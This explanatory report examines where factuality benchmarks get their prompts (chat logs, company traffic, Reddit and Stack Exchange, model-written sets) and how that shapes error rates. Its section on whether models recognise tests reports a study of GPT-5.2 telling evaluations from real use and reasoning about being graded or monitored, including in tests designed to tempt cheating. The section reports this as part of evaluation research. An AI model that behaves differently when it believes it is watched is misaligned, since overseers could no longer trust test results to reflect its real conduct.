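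WildChat-4.8M, an enlarged version of the log, includes newer conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, cleaned it and kept 2,522,330 conversations from March 2023 to the end of July 2025. But the later part of the log has huge spikes in conversations per day, and much of this activity does not look like conversation, so the study used only the part before September 2024. A benchmark builder who wants prompts from 2025 would first have to separate the prompts people wrote from whatever caused the spikes.

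Prompts can also be sampled at random instead of selected for difficulty. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, a recent study of how conversations go wrong, took the English conversations in the original WildChat, removed immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 of the rest at random. A factuality benchmark could do the same and then keep only the prompts with verifiable answers. It would contain many easy questions and require more checking for each error found, but its score would give some indication of how accurately a model answers the questions the log's users ask.

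The right answer to a prompt can change over time. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang et al., 2026) found that a considerable share of the samples in widely used factuality benchmarks are out of date, which makes the scores unreliable. FactBench has no fixed reference answers to go out of date, because its checker searches the web each time, but its users' needs have changed since they wrote their prompts. Someone who asked for a graphics card recommendation in 2023 was choosing among that year's cards, and a model answering the same prompt today has to guess whether to recommend one of those or a newer one.

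## Taking prompts from a company's own user traffic

A company that runs a chatbot can take last month's conversations, strip out names and account details, give the users' messages to an unreleased model, and count the errors in the new answers. The prompts are more recent than logs from 2023, and they come from the people who will use the new model. Outsiders can't do this because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), two OpenAI researchers, note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that companies usually can't share them even with academics or safety organisations.

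OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes results from such tests in its system cards, the documents on safety and performance that accompany its new models. Some tests use a representative sample of conversations to estimate how often users encounter errors. Others use conversations in which users reported factual errors, to check whether a new model still makes them.

A model's error rate on prompts that users reported may differ from its error rate across all traffic. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, 50,000 of them contain an error, and users report 1,000 of those. If a new model gets 300 of the reported prompts wrong, its error rate on that set is 30%, but we don't know how often it would fail on the other 999,000.

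### GPT-5 on ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has the clearest published figures for ordinary use. OpenAI gave four models prompts that it describes as representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. A language model with web access then extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for major and minor errors. Two of the models, gpt-5-thinking and o3, reason at length before answering, and the other two are faster. OpenAI charted these results:

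| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The incorrect claims include minor errors, but the next column counts only answers with at least one major error. We can estimate from the first and last columns that o3 made about 1.1 incorrect claims per answer. Only 22% of its answers had a major error, so most of its mistakes must have been minor or concentrated in a few answers.

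The last column also shows that gpt-5-main made fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. Its error rate per claim was 26% lower, but by the same estimate its answers contained about 38% fewer incorrect claims, because they contained fewer claims overall. Some of the drop in answers with a major error, from 20.6% to 11.6%, may therefore come from gpt-5-main making fewer claims.

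The grader is the weak point. People who independently judged the claims it had extracted agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch errors the people had missed. That is plausible, but a company's review of its own grader is not strong evidence. If the people checked an ordinary mix of claims, they disagreed with the grader about twice as often as o3 made errors, and more than five times as often as gpt-5-thinking did. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the error rates themselves, provided the grader makes similar mistakes on every model's answers.

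### The same models on public prompts

OpenAI also tested the models on FActScore's biography requests and on LongFact, whose questions a language model wrote. o3 graded these answers by listing the factual claims relevant to each prompt, checking them in batches of ten with a browsing tool, and marking each one true, false or unsure. On these prompts, gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3, with browsing on or off. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 40% for gpt-5-thinking and 46% for o3 with web access off.

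| Prompts | Browsing | How OpenAI judged the answers | o3's error rate relative to gpt-5-thinking's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations | On | Language model with web access | 2.8 times |
| LongFact and FActScore | On and off | o3 with web access | More than 5 times |
| SimpleQA | Off | Comparison with a reference answer | 1.15 times |

Depending on the row, GPT-5's advantage over o3 is either slight or fivefold. The prompts probably explain much of this spread, since biographies, obscure trivia and everyday requests test different things. The grading also differed. SimpleQA scores a whole short answer, while the other tests score individual claims, and only the o3 grader could mark a claim "unsure". That grader also checked o3's own answers, so it may have missed false claims that o3 treats as true.

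LongFact and FActScore with browsing on are the closest match to the ChatGPT test, but their grading procedure is different. OpenAI could have isolated the effect of the prompts by using the same grader and rules for both kinds of prompt. Without that, we can't say how much of the difference between 2.8 and 5 comes from using real conversations.

### Relative cuts and starting rates

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant, the new default model in ChatGPT, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, such as medical, legal or financial questions. OpenAI also reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. News reports such as Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) repeated both figures.

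These cuts are relative, so their effect for a user depends on the starting error rate. A 37.3% cut lowers an error rate of 40% to 25.1%, which is about 15 fewer errors per 100 claims. The same cut lowers a rate of 5% to 3.1%, which is about two fewer errors per 100 claims.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) charts the rates and explains the three sets of prompts behind them:

- prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that involve a lot of facts
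- conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors
- difficult medical, legal and financial prompts

OpenAI warns that it selected the prompts to show where the model is most likely to hallucinate, and that the rates do not reflect how often ChatGPT makes errors overall. The fact-heavy set is closest to ordinary use, but neither percentage in the announcement comes from it.

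OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for two models released in August, uses the same three categories. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's in all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were over 60% lower on the high-stakes prompts but only about 30% lower on the other two sets. If GPT-5.5 Instant had a 10% error rate on flagged conversations, Sol's would be about 4% and Luna's about 7%.

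This is better evidence than the GPT-5 comparison that prompts matter, because OpenAI describes one grading method for all three sets. The high-stakes result alone would suggest that the smaller model was as factual as the larger one. We can't tell whether the difference comes from the subject matter or from how OpenAI selected the prompts.

Measured factuality also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers the larger model released in April, reports that on flagged conversations GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

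A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If each claim has a chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an answer makes ten claims and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, 65.1% of answers contain a mistake. Lowering the chance by 23%, to 7.7%, would reduce that share to 55.1% if answers stayed the same length. If they grew to 13 claims, the share would be 64.7%, almost the same as before. These figures are only illustrative because they treat errors as independent, and real errors tend to cluster.

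In the example, "23% more likely to be correct" is taken to mean 23% fewer errors, which may not be what OpenAI meant. The literal meaning is possible only if GPT-5.4 got at most 81% of its claims right, because a 23% increase from any higher rate would exceed 100%. Knowing GPT-5.4's actual rate would settle which meaning is correct.

### Errors that users reported

The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) covers only conversations in which a user had flagged an error. OpenAI measured whether each answer contained any factual error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones, especially at the fastest settings with the least reasoning. OpenAI cautions that it expects much higher error rates on these conversations than in ordinary use.

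The measure is useful because repeating an error that a user has already complained about is a serious failure. But it gives little information about how often an ordinary Astra user encounters an error, which the GPT-5 card tried to estimate a year earlier.

Flagged conversations can also make a new model look better than it is. If models A and B each get 10% of all prompts wrong, and we collect only the prompts on which A failed, A might fail on 60% of them when it answers again, because many of its mistakes are repeatable. B has different weaknesses and might fail on 30%. B would then appear to make half as many errors as A, although the two are equally accurate overall. OpenAI took its flagged conversations from users of its "prior models", so the bias against Sol depends on how many of those conversations were with Sol.

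Relying on users to flag errors adds another bias, because they can only report the errors they notice. Someone asking about restaurants in their own town will spot one that closed years ago, but someone asking about an unfamiliar medicine may believe a wrong answer and not flag it. Flagged conversations therefore probably contain too few of the errors that mislead people most. Users can also wrongly flag a true statement.

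User reactions are still useful for finding problems. OpenAI had language models search for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and these were roughly twice as likely to contain undesirable behaviour by the model. An error rate calculated from these conversations would therefore be too high.

### What people ask ChatGPT

Even a representative sample gives an average over whatever people happen to be asking. In the largest study of what people ask, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. A language model sorted the messages by topic, using up to ten earlier messages as context because a message like "10 more" means nothing on its own.

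| Topic | Share in July 2024 | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | about 29% | about 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | just over 7% |

"Seeking information" covers facts that should be the same for everyone, including product information and recipes. The qualifying times for the Boston Marathon belong here, while a training plan for a particular runner counts as practical guidance. Practical guidance also includes tutoring, how-to advice and health, so many of its answers contain facts that a checker could verify. A factuality benchmark should therefore represent at least a quarter of messages, and perhaps about half. Writing requests would add little, since about two thirds of them ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text the user supplied.

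Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted. Across the whole period, users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and did neither in 11%. The 49% figure is too broad for our purpose because it includes requests for opinions and personal advice.

The growth in information-seeking could by itself change a company's measured error rate. If a model made errors in 10% of its answers to such requests and 4% of its other answers, its overall rate would have risen from 4.8% to 5.4% over the year with no change in the model. A company that tests each year's model on that year's traffic would therefore confuse changes in the traffic with changes in the model. Running both models on the same conversations avoids this.

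Samples of traffic can also leave out many users and conversations. Chatterji and colleagues excluded business accounts, people who weren't logged in, users who said they were under 18, deleted conversations and anyone who had opted out of sharing data for training. Among users who gave their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages.

Other chatbots have different users. Programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages but 33% of work-related conversations in a study of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Part of the gap arises because the Claude figure covers only work, but Chatterji and colleagues think the two products also attract different people. An average error rate for ChatGPT could therefore be wrong for Claude even if the two models were equally accurate on every topic.

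### Forecasting behaviour before a release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested how well real conversations predict what a new model will do. They took random conversations with an existing OpenAI model, kept everything up to a chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then looked for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. After the release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations to check the forecast. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

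Most of the behaviours were things like hateful content or false claims about using a tool, but one category, "fabricated facts", is closely related to factuality. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 127 such cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 322. Assuming that the new model would behave like its predecessor would have given a closer forecast, 268. Across all the categories and three releases, the predicted and actual rates matched fairly well, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

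The category is much narrower than factual error in general. A rate of 322 per 100,000 is about 0.3% of replies, whereas 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's answers had a major error in the earlier test. OpenAI's factuality figures therefore aren't necessarily off by a similar factor, but the result shows that a large random sample of real prompts doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate.

Williams and colleagues traced the largest forecasting errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved, and less to changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. A factuality test that uses real prompts but a different search tool, or none, could misjudge the product's factuality for the same reason.

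The mix of conversations also shifts over time, so a sample from one month may describe the next month poorly. For many behaviours, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than when the next model replaced it. Users' habits may not be the only cause, because OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models in those periods.

Privacy protection can also interfere with the measurement. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports an apparent increase in fabricated facts on representative prompts, but suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms, perhaps more for one model than for the other. For example, if the software deleted the name of a user's employer, a correct statement about the company could look invented. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so their sample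 may well underrepresent medical, legal and confidential questions.

### Whether models recognise tests

Real conversations have another possible advantage. If a model detects that it is being tested, it may behave differently, and the results will not reflect ordinary use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each transcript of its own work came from real use or an evaluation.

| Source of the transcript | Share classified as an evaluation |
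|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% |
| Simulated conversations built from real prompts | 5.12% |
| Six groups of conventional tests | 98.9% to 100% |

The conventional tests included competition mathematics, programming tasks and checks for whether a model would scheme against its developers. GPT-5.2's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

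So GPT-5.2 classifies artificial tests as evaluations far more often than it does real conversations. It seems to identify tests by their format. These results don't show that it can detect whether a person or a language model wrote a prompt, because people wrote the competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.2 still classified 99.9% of those transcripts as evaluations.

Spotting a test when asked is also different from noticing one while answering. The researchers searched the model's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how someone would grade or monitor it, and found them in 0.12% of real conversations, 1.46% of the mathematics transcripts and 76% of transcripts from tests designed to tempt the model into cheating.

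None of the six groups was a factuality benchmark, and the study did not measure whether recognising a test affected accuracy. Any effect on factuality scores is therefore still speculation. A model might easily recognise FActScore's identical biography requests, and might then check its facts more carefully or guess more freely rather than leave something out.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's test of GPT-5 on ChatGPT conversations because they don't have the prompts. They can more easily check the LongFact and FActScore results, since both prompt sets are public and OpenAI published its grading instructions for them.

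A public log can partly replace the private data. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the simulation with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat and compared the results with rates from ChatGPT itself. On average, the estimates were within roughly a factor of three of the real rates, even though the conversations were two to three years old. The estimates also put models in roughly the right order for many behaviours, though far from perfectly.

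That is encouraging for ordinary chat, but less so for factuality. The estimates were worst for six behaviours, including "fabricated facts", that the researchers associate with tool use and longer tasks. Errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. That figure is for the group, so the error for fabricated facts alone may be smaller, but WildChat is still a doubtful guide to how often a current model makes things up. Only a company with access to the real conversations can check how far off the WildChat estimates are.

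## Taking prompts from community forums

Forums such as Reddit and Stack Exchange hold real questions that anyone can read, usually with answers from other people. A benchmark builder can compare a model's answer with those replies to see what the model left out. By contrast, outsiders can't see the prompts users send to companies, and public chat logs pair each question with a chatbot's answer, which may be wrong.

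Forum users write their questions for other people, so the questions aren't strictly in-the-wild prompts. Forum users also tend to ask for different things than people who prompt a language model.

### Questions that begin with "why"

Reddit has thousands of forums called subreddits, each with its own subject and rules. On r/explainlikeimfive, members try to explain things so that a five-year-old could follow. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) collected 272,000 questions from this subreddit and compared their first words with those in other question sets.

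| Question set | Why | How | What | Who | Which | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 (r/explainlikeimfive) | 44.8% | 27.1% | 18.3% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 131 words |
| MS MARCO (Bing searches) | 1.7% | 16.8% | 35.0% | 3.3% | 1.8% | 14 words |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 1.4% | 8.9% | 45.3% | 9.6% | 4.4% | 3 words |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.2% | 3.9% | 32.6% | 16.8% | 41.8% | 2 words |

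The published shares for ELI5 add up to 112%, so they are only approximate, but the contrast is too large for that to matter.

*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) includes a question from the same forum about why people go bald on top but keep some hair at the sides. An encyclopedic prompt might ask which hormone is involved, which can be answered with a name. Answering the forum question requires explaining what the hormone does and why it affects one part of the scalp more than another. In two invented examples, someone on r/AskHistorians might ask why the western Roman Empire fell so long before the eastern one, and someone on r/askscience might ask why ice floats. Trivia questions on these subjects would ask for the year the western empire fell or the density of ice.

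Explanations are harder to check than names and dates. All the facts in an explanation can be true while the causal link between them is false, and a checker that judges the facts one by one may never test the link. Long answers also contain much that doesn't itself answer the question. *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, a 2022 study of long answers, found that about half the sentences gave examples, background or other supporting material, and a checker will judge the claims in those sentences too.

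Forums may attract "why" questions because search engines handle them badly. *CrowdSTAR* (2014) describes a survey about 1,000 questions from the forum Quora, in which people tended to prefer a human answer over a search engine for questions starting with "why". Some people who would have gone to a forum in 2014 now probably ask a chatbot first, so recent forum data may include more questions that a chatbot failed to answer.

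### Whose questions reach a forum

A benchmark's builder largely decides its topics by choosing the subreddits. A set drawn from r/askscience and r/AskHistorians will contain far more science and history than ChatGPT's traffic, where practical guidance and writing together made up about half of messages in mid-2025. It will have few of the travel plans, medical questions and recipes that are most common in FactBench. Other subreddits would give a different mix. For example, r/AskNYC covers a single city and r/AskDocs covers health.

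The askers also differ in that they are willing to post in public and wait for a reply, and their questions have to interest strangers. Forums therefore probably under-represent private matters and requests about one person's circumstances.

Filtering by popularity changes the mix of questions again. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) examined Stack Exchange questions from July 2024 to July 2025. In its examples, questions about new technologies drew many views and had wording that was hard for a language model to predict, while questions about basic topics drew few views and were easy to predict. If this pattern is general, a benchmark builder who keeps the most popular questions will collect more questions on topics where models have the least knowledge.

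Forum questions often rest on a false premise. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) found false premises in 25% of its questions from online forums. An example from the subreddit r/explainlikeimfive is "How do Jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems?" The top-voted answer points out that jellyfish do have a nervous system, though no brain. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (Sachdeva, Song and colleagues, 2024), hired experts judged about 40% of the technology and economics questions they read from the same subreddit to be misinformed. Chatbot users make such mistakes too, but forum users often ask about subjects they barely know.

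### How FactRBench uses human answers

FactRBench, introduced in *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), combines 447 forum questions with 649 chatbot prompts from FactBench. The forum questions come from r/askscience, r/AskHistorians, r/AskEngineers and r/AskEconomics, whose moderators expect answers to rest on evidence. All were posted after January 2024 and had at least two answers, each with more than 35 upvotes and at least 70 words.

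Liu and colleagues removed questions that had no definite set of facts to cover, such as a request for the top ten restaurants in Tokyo. This removed about a third of FactBench's thousand prompts, probably including many requests for recommendations.

The checker VeriFact splits an answer into facts as SAFE does, and three language models then look for information lost in the process. In one example, an answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20% to 50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the claim about the fall but left out the condition, which VeriFact restores before checking the claim. Such omissions matter in explanations, which often contain conditions and causes. When annotators repaired incomplete facts by hand, 24.9% of the repaired facts received a different verdict, and fewer counted as supported.

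To measure recall, VeriFact built a list of reference facts for each prompt. For the Reddit questions, it extracted the facts from human answers. Each question had an average of 2.83 answers, with about 64 facts in each. The FactBench prompts had no human answers, so VeriFact had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B answer them and listed the facts it found support for, about 71 per answer. Llama 3.3 70B then judged which listed facts a tested model's answer supported. An answer that supports 30 of 180 listed facts has a recall of 16.7%.

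All twelve tested models had lower precision and much lower recall on the Reddit questions.

| Model | Precision, FactBench | Precision, Reddit | Recall, FactBench | Recall, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 80.7% | 77.1% | 16.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3% | 75.4% | 69.4% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.5% | 79.5% | 70.7% | 17.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% | 70.7% | 52.0% | 12.8% |
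| Mistral 24B | 83.6% | 75.5% | 61.5% | 17.5% |
| Mistral 123B | 85.2% | 77.9% | 67.3% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% | 55.4% | 54.3% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.4% | 69.7% | 58.0% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.8% | 73.2% | 68.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 8B | 76.1% | 73.6% | 58.7% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.1% | 79.4% | 62.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.0% | 78.0% | 64.1% | 16.3% |

Precision falls by 6.5 points on average, with drops ranging from 2.5 points for Qwen2.5 8B to 12.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. The two kinds of prompt differ in more than their source, so the fall may not mean that forum questions are harder.

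### Why recall collapses

Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the human answers, which they describe as far more diverse than answers from language models. This explanation is convincing for recall, because their averages imply that the four models that supplied the FactBench lists largely repeated one another. The four models averaged about 71 facts per answer, which adds up to roughly 285 facts per prompt. GPT-4o's answers averaged only about 84 claims but covered 77% of the list. If each claim covers about one distinct fact, the 285 facts include no more than about 110 different ones.

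The four models also had an advantage on FactBench because their answers helped to form the lists, and Liu and colleagues mark those scores as possibly inflated. The four models took the top four places for recall on FactBench, but came first, fifth, seventh and ninth on the Reddit questions.

This advantage explains only a small part of the drop. About a quarter of the reference facts on FactBench came from GPT-4o. Even if the model recalled all of those, its recall on the rest would be about 69%. Recall also fell steeply for the models that supplied no reference facts, from 52–67% on FactBench to 13–17% on Reddit.

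A recall of 16.5% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o's answer left out five sixths of what the asker needed. Sachdeva and colleagues' experts found that human answers to forum questions often digress, and any fact in a digression can end up on the list. Scoring one Reddit answer against the facts from the others would help. If well-regarded human answers also got about 17%, the low figure would reflect how varied good answers are much more than how well the models perform.

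Recall can still reveal a real failing, especially on "why" questions. One question in FactRBench asks why English isn't the official language of the United States, even though official documents are in English. Llama 3.1 70B replied that English is the most widely spoken language but that the country has no official one. The answer gave no reason, while the reference facts mention immigration and concerns about discrimination. Its precision was 100%, but its recall was 34%.

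### Whether forum questions are harder

Liu and colleagues' explanation works less well for precision, because precision doesn't use the reference facts. Precision depends on whether the checker finds evidence for what the model said, which also differs between the two parts of the benchmark.

To make the test repeatable, Liu and colleagues checked claims against stored web pages instead of running new searches. For FactBench prompts, these were the pages VeriFact had found while checking the four models' answers, and for Reddit questions, the pages it had found while checking the human answers. A newly tested model is likely to make claims like other models' claims, so the FactBench pages are more likely to cover its claims. An equally accurate answer to a Reddit question could score lower because nobody had searched for its claims. This would affect every model, so all twelve doing worse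 on Reddit questions doesn't rule it out.

Liu and colleagues took 200 answers from two of the models, half to each kind of prompt, and judged the claims once using the stored pages and again using live Google searches. The percentages show the share of claims that were supported.

| Model and evidence | FactBench prompts | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, stored pages | 68% | 56% |
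| Llama 3.1 70B, live search | 78% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, stored pages | 60% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, live search | 76% | 81% |

Live search cut Llama's gap from 12 points to 6. Qwen did better on the Reddit questions with either kind of evidence. Live search also contradicted a slightly smaller share of claims on Reddit questions (6% against 8% for Llama, and 4% against 7% for Qwen), so by that measure the forum questions were a little easier.

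The sample is too small to settle the matter. Qwen's precision on FactBench prompts was 60% with stored pages in this check but 85% in the full benchmark, which suggests an unusual sample or a different way of averaging. On the other side, FactBench's builders chose prompts that had drawn bad answers, so ordinary forum questions should look easier by comparison, but in the full results they don't. However, the FactBench prompts that Liu and colleagues removed may have been among its hardest, since requests for lists of places and products encourage models to make things up.

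Forum questions may well be somewhat harder, but FactRBench is weak evidence that they are. A fairer test would have the same four models answer the Reddit questions, gather pages from those answers as well, and compare precision again.

### Upvotes as a sign of truth

Using human answers as references assumes that they are good, which builders usually judge by votes. Fan and colleagues accepted a question if it and at least one answer had a score of two or more, and used the highest-scoring answer as the reference. They read 500 question-answer pairs and, judging by the web text they had collected for each question, found that 94.5% of the answers fully addressed the question. This suggests that most answers were relevant and complete, but the checkers were not specialists in each subject.

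Xu and colleagues hired specialists in seven fields and showed them two human answers to the same question, one with more upvotes than the other. The specialists preferred the answer with more upvotes 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 80% for history, 50% for physics and 40% for technology, though each field had ten or fewer pairs.

Vote counts also depend on how many people saw the question. *PEPT* (2023), a paper on finding experts in forums, notes that a low score need not mean a poor answer, because some questions are less popular. FactRBench's threshold of 35 upvotes therefore selects for popular questions as well as good answers. Style matters too, and *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) found that r/AskHistorians and r/askscience favoured comments in more common and repetitive language. In *ReFACT* (2025), Wang,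 Preiß and colleagues warn that jokes can distort votes even on the strictly moderated r/askscience.

Top-voted answers can still contain errors. In Sachdeva and colleagues' data, the top-voted answer on why some countries can't build nuclear weapons includes the claim that uranium is a fairly rare element, which the expert who checked it marked as false. If that claim were on a reference list, an accurate model would score lower on recall for leaving it out.

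Liu and colleagues' averages also suggest that unsupported claims may be common in Reddit answers. They count an average of about 64 claims per Reddit answer, but only 44 "reference claims", or 69%, compared with 78% to 85% for the four language models. VeriFact probably found no support for nearly a third of the claims in the human answers. But the paper elsewhere gives 64 as the number of reference facts, so it isn't clear whether the unsupported claims were kept as reference facts. These claims aren't necessarily false, since an engineer writing from experience may know things that no web page confirms.

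Readers have also come to prefer models' answers. In 2019, Fan and colleagues' raters chose the human answer over their best model's in 86% of cases. Xu and colleagues' experts later preferred GPT-3's answers 61.8% of the time, and Sachdeva and colleagues' experts preferred GPT-4's 80.7% of the time. Sachdeva and colleagues suspect that fluency explains part of this, and they found that both kinds of answer scored well on factuality. The preference therefore doesn't prove that the models' answers are more accurate, but it does make top-voted replies a doubtful standard for a complete answer.

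The reference facts can instead be taken from documents. *Beyond Precision* (2026) searches for material relevant to the question and extracts the facts from it. The resulting list doesn't depend on votes or on any one writer's digressions, but its quality is limited by the quality of the search.

### Threads that models have already read

Public threads and their answers can end up in training data, and a model trained on a thread may repeat its contents. Researchers have therefore collected newer questions. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) used r/AskReddit threads from September 2025, and earlier studies did the same for the models of their day.

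| Study | Threads from | Tested models' training data ended |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | July to December 2021 | June 2021 |
| Sachdeva and colleagues | November 2022 to March 2023 | September 2021 |
| Liu and colleagues | After January 2024 | Before the threads, according to Liu and colleagues |
| Krishnappa and colleagues | September 2025 | December 2024 at the latest |

The protection lasts only until developers train newer models. A model released in late 2026 could have been trained on all of these threads, so a high score on FactRBench today might partly reflect memorization. Even for older models, a recent date doesn't guarantee a new question, because people ask the same things year after year. Fan and colleagues compared the words in questions to keep similar ones from appearing in both their training and test sets, but *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*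 (2021) still found many paraphrases shared between the two.

Models that can search the web pose a separate problem because they can find a forum thread during the test, whatever its date. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one older medical benchmark through search. The answers to forum questions are in the original threads, which benchmark builders can block. Fan and colleagues, for example, excluded Reddit from the web pages they supplied to their models.

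In newer threads, someone may have pasted in a chatbot's answer. Sachdeva and colleagues ran the human answers through GPTZero, a program that tries to detect text written by language models. It flagged none, but they acknowledge that such programs are unreliable. The risk of pasted answers is greater for questions from 2024 onwards, when far more people were using chatbots.

### Forum-based sets since 2025

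Several recent datasets use forum questions to test something narrower than FactRBench does. *MedRedFlag* (2026) has over 1,100 health questions from r/AskDocs in which the asker assumed something false and a clinician redirected them. It measures whether a model addresses the mistake and avoids giving information that would reinforce it. *XYBench* (2026) covers similar misconceptions in questions from Stack Overflow, Stack Exchange and WikiHow. False assumptions are common in forum questions, but these datasets include only questions that contain them, so their results can't serve as general error rates.

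ReFACT starts from 1,001 real question-and-answer pairs on r/askscience, but its errors are synthetic. A language model altered correct answers, for example changing "DNA" to "RNA", and human annotators kept the versions that were plausible and false. Models then had to spot the error. GPT-4o correctly judged 67% of answers shown alone, but only 60% when it saw the true and false versions side by side. Checkers that rely on a model of that generation may miss subtle errors in scientific explanations, although most also consult web evidence, which GPT-4o didn't have here.

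Other sets have no authoritative answers. UQ (2025) contains 500 Stack Exchange questions that nobody had solved. RECOM treats the replies on r/AskReddit as the community's views rather than as correct answers, since a popular opinion need not be correct. It also shows that it is hard to score answers by their resemblance to human replies. One common measure of similarity in meaning clearly separated answers to the right question from answers to a random one, but gave five different models almost the same score.

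*LocalBench* (2025) uses threads from local subreddits as source material. A language model reads a thread about a US county and produces one question with exactly one correct answer. It is instructed to use the original poster's question where possible and to avoid vague "why" questions. The resulting questions are much easier to grade than an ordinary thread, but the rules exclude many of the open-ended questions typical of forums. When the original question doesn't fit the rules, the model writes the wording.

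## Writing prompts with a language model

A benchmark builder who can't find suitable questions can have a language model write them. LocalBench does this for some of its questions, and other benchmarks get nearly all their prompts this way.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) notes that human-written test sets are slow and expensive to build, and that new models can outgrow them within months. A language model can instead cheaply write thousands of prompts on any topics the builder chooses, and no user's private details end up in the published set. If the prompts leak into training data, the builder can generate new ones.

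Writing prompts with a model also allows controlled comparisons. A benchmark builder can ask the same question about a famous painter, an obscure one and one who never existed, so that the prompts differ only in the painter. A chat log is unlikely to contain such a matched set.

But the builder also gives up some control. If the builder asks for a question about architecture, the generator selects the building, the fact and the phrasing. These selections can make the test easier or harder than one made of questions from real people.

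### LongFact

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced LongFact, along with the SAFE checker, in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. They picked 38 topics by hand and had GPT-4 write one prompt per call. Each call included ten example prompts. People wrote the first examples, and GPT-4's own prompts gradually replaced them. After removing near-duplicates, they kept 30 prompts per topic about concepts and 30 about particular objects, or 2,280 in all.

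Each topic therefore makes up 2.6% of the set, regardless of how often people ask about it. Having 60 prompts on each topic helps identify the topics a model is weak on. A smaller sample loses this advantage. *Beyond Precision* used 200 LongFact prompts and kept the balance of topics, which leaves about five per topic.

Recent models make few errors on LongFact. The ranges below come from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, which cover OpenAI models released in 2024 and 2025.

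| Prompts | Browsing off, seven models | Browsing on, five models |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.8% to 5.9% | 0.6% to 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.1% to 9.6% | 0.8% to 5.1% |
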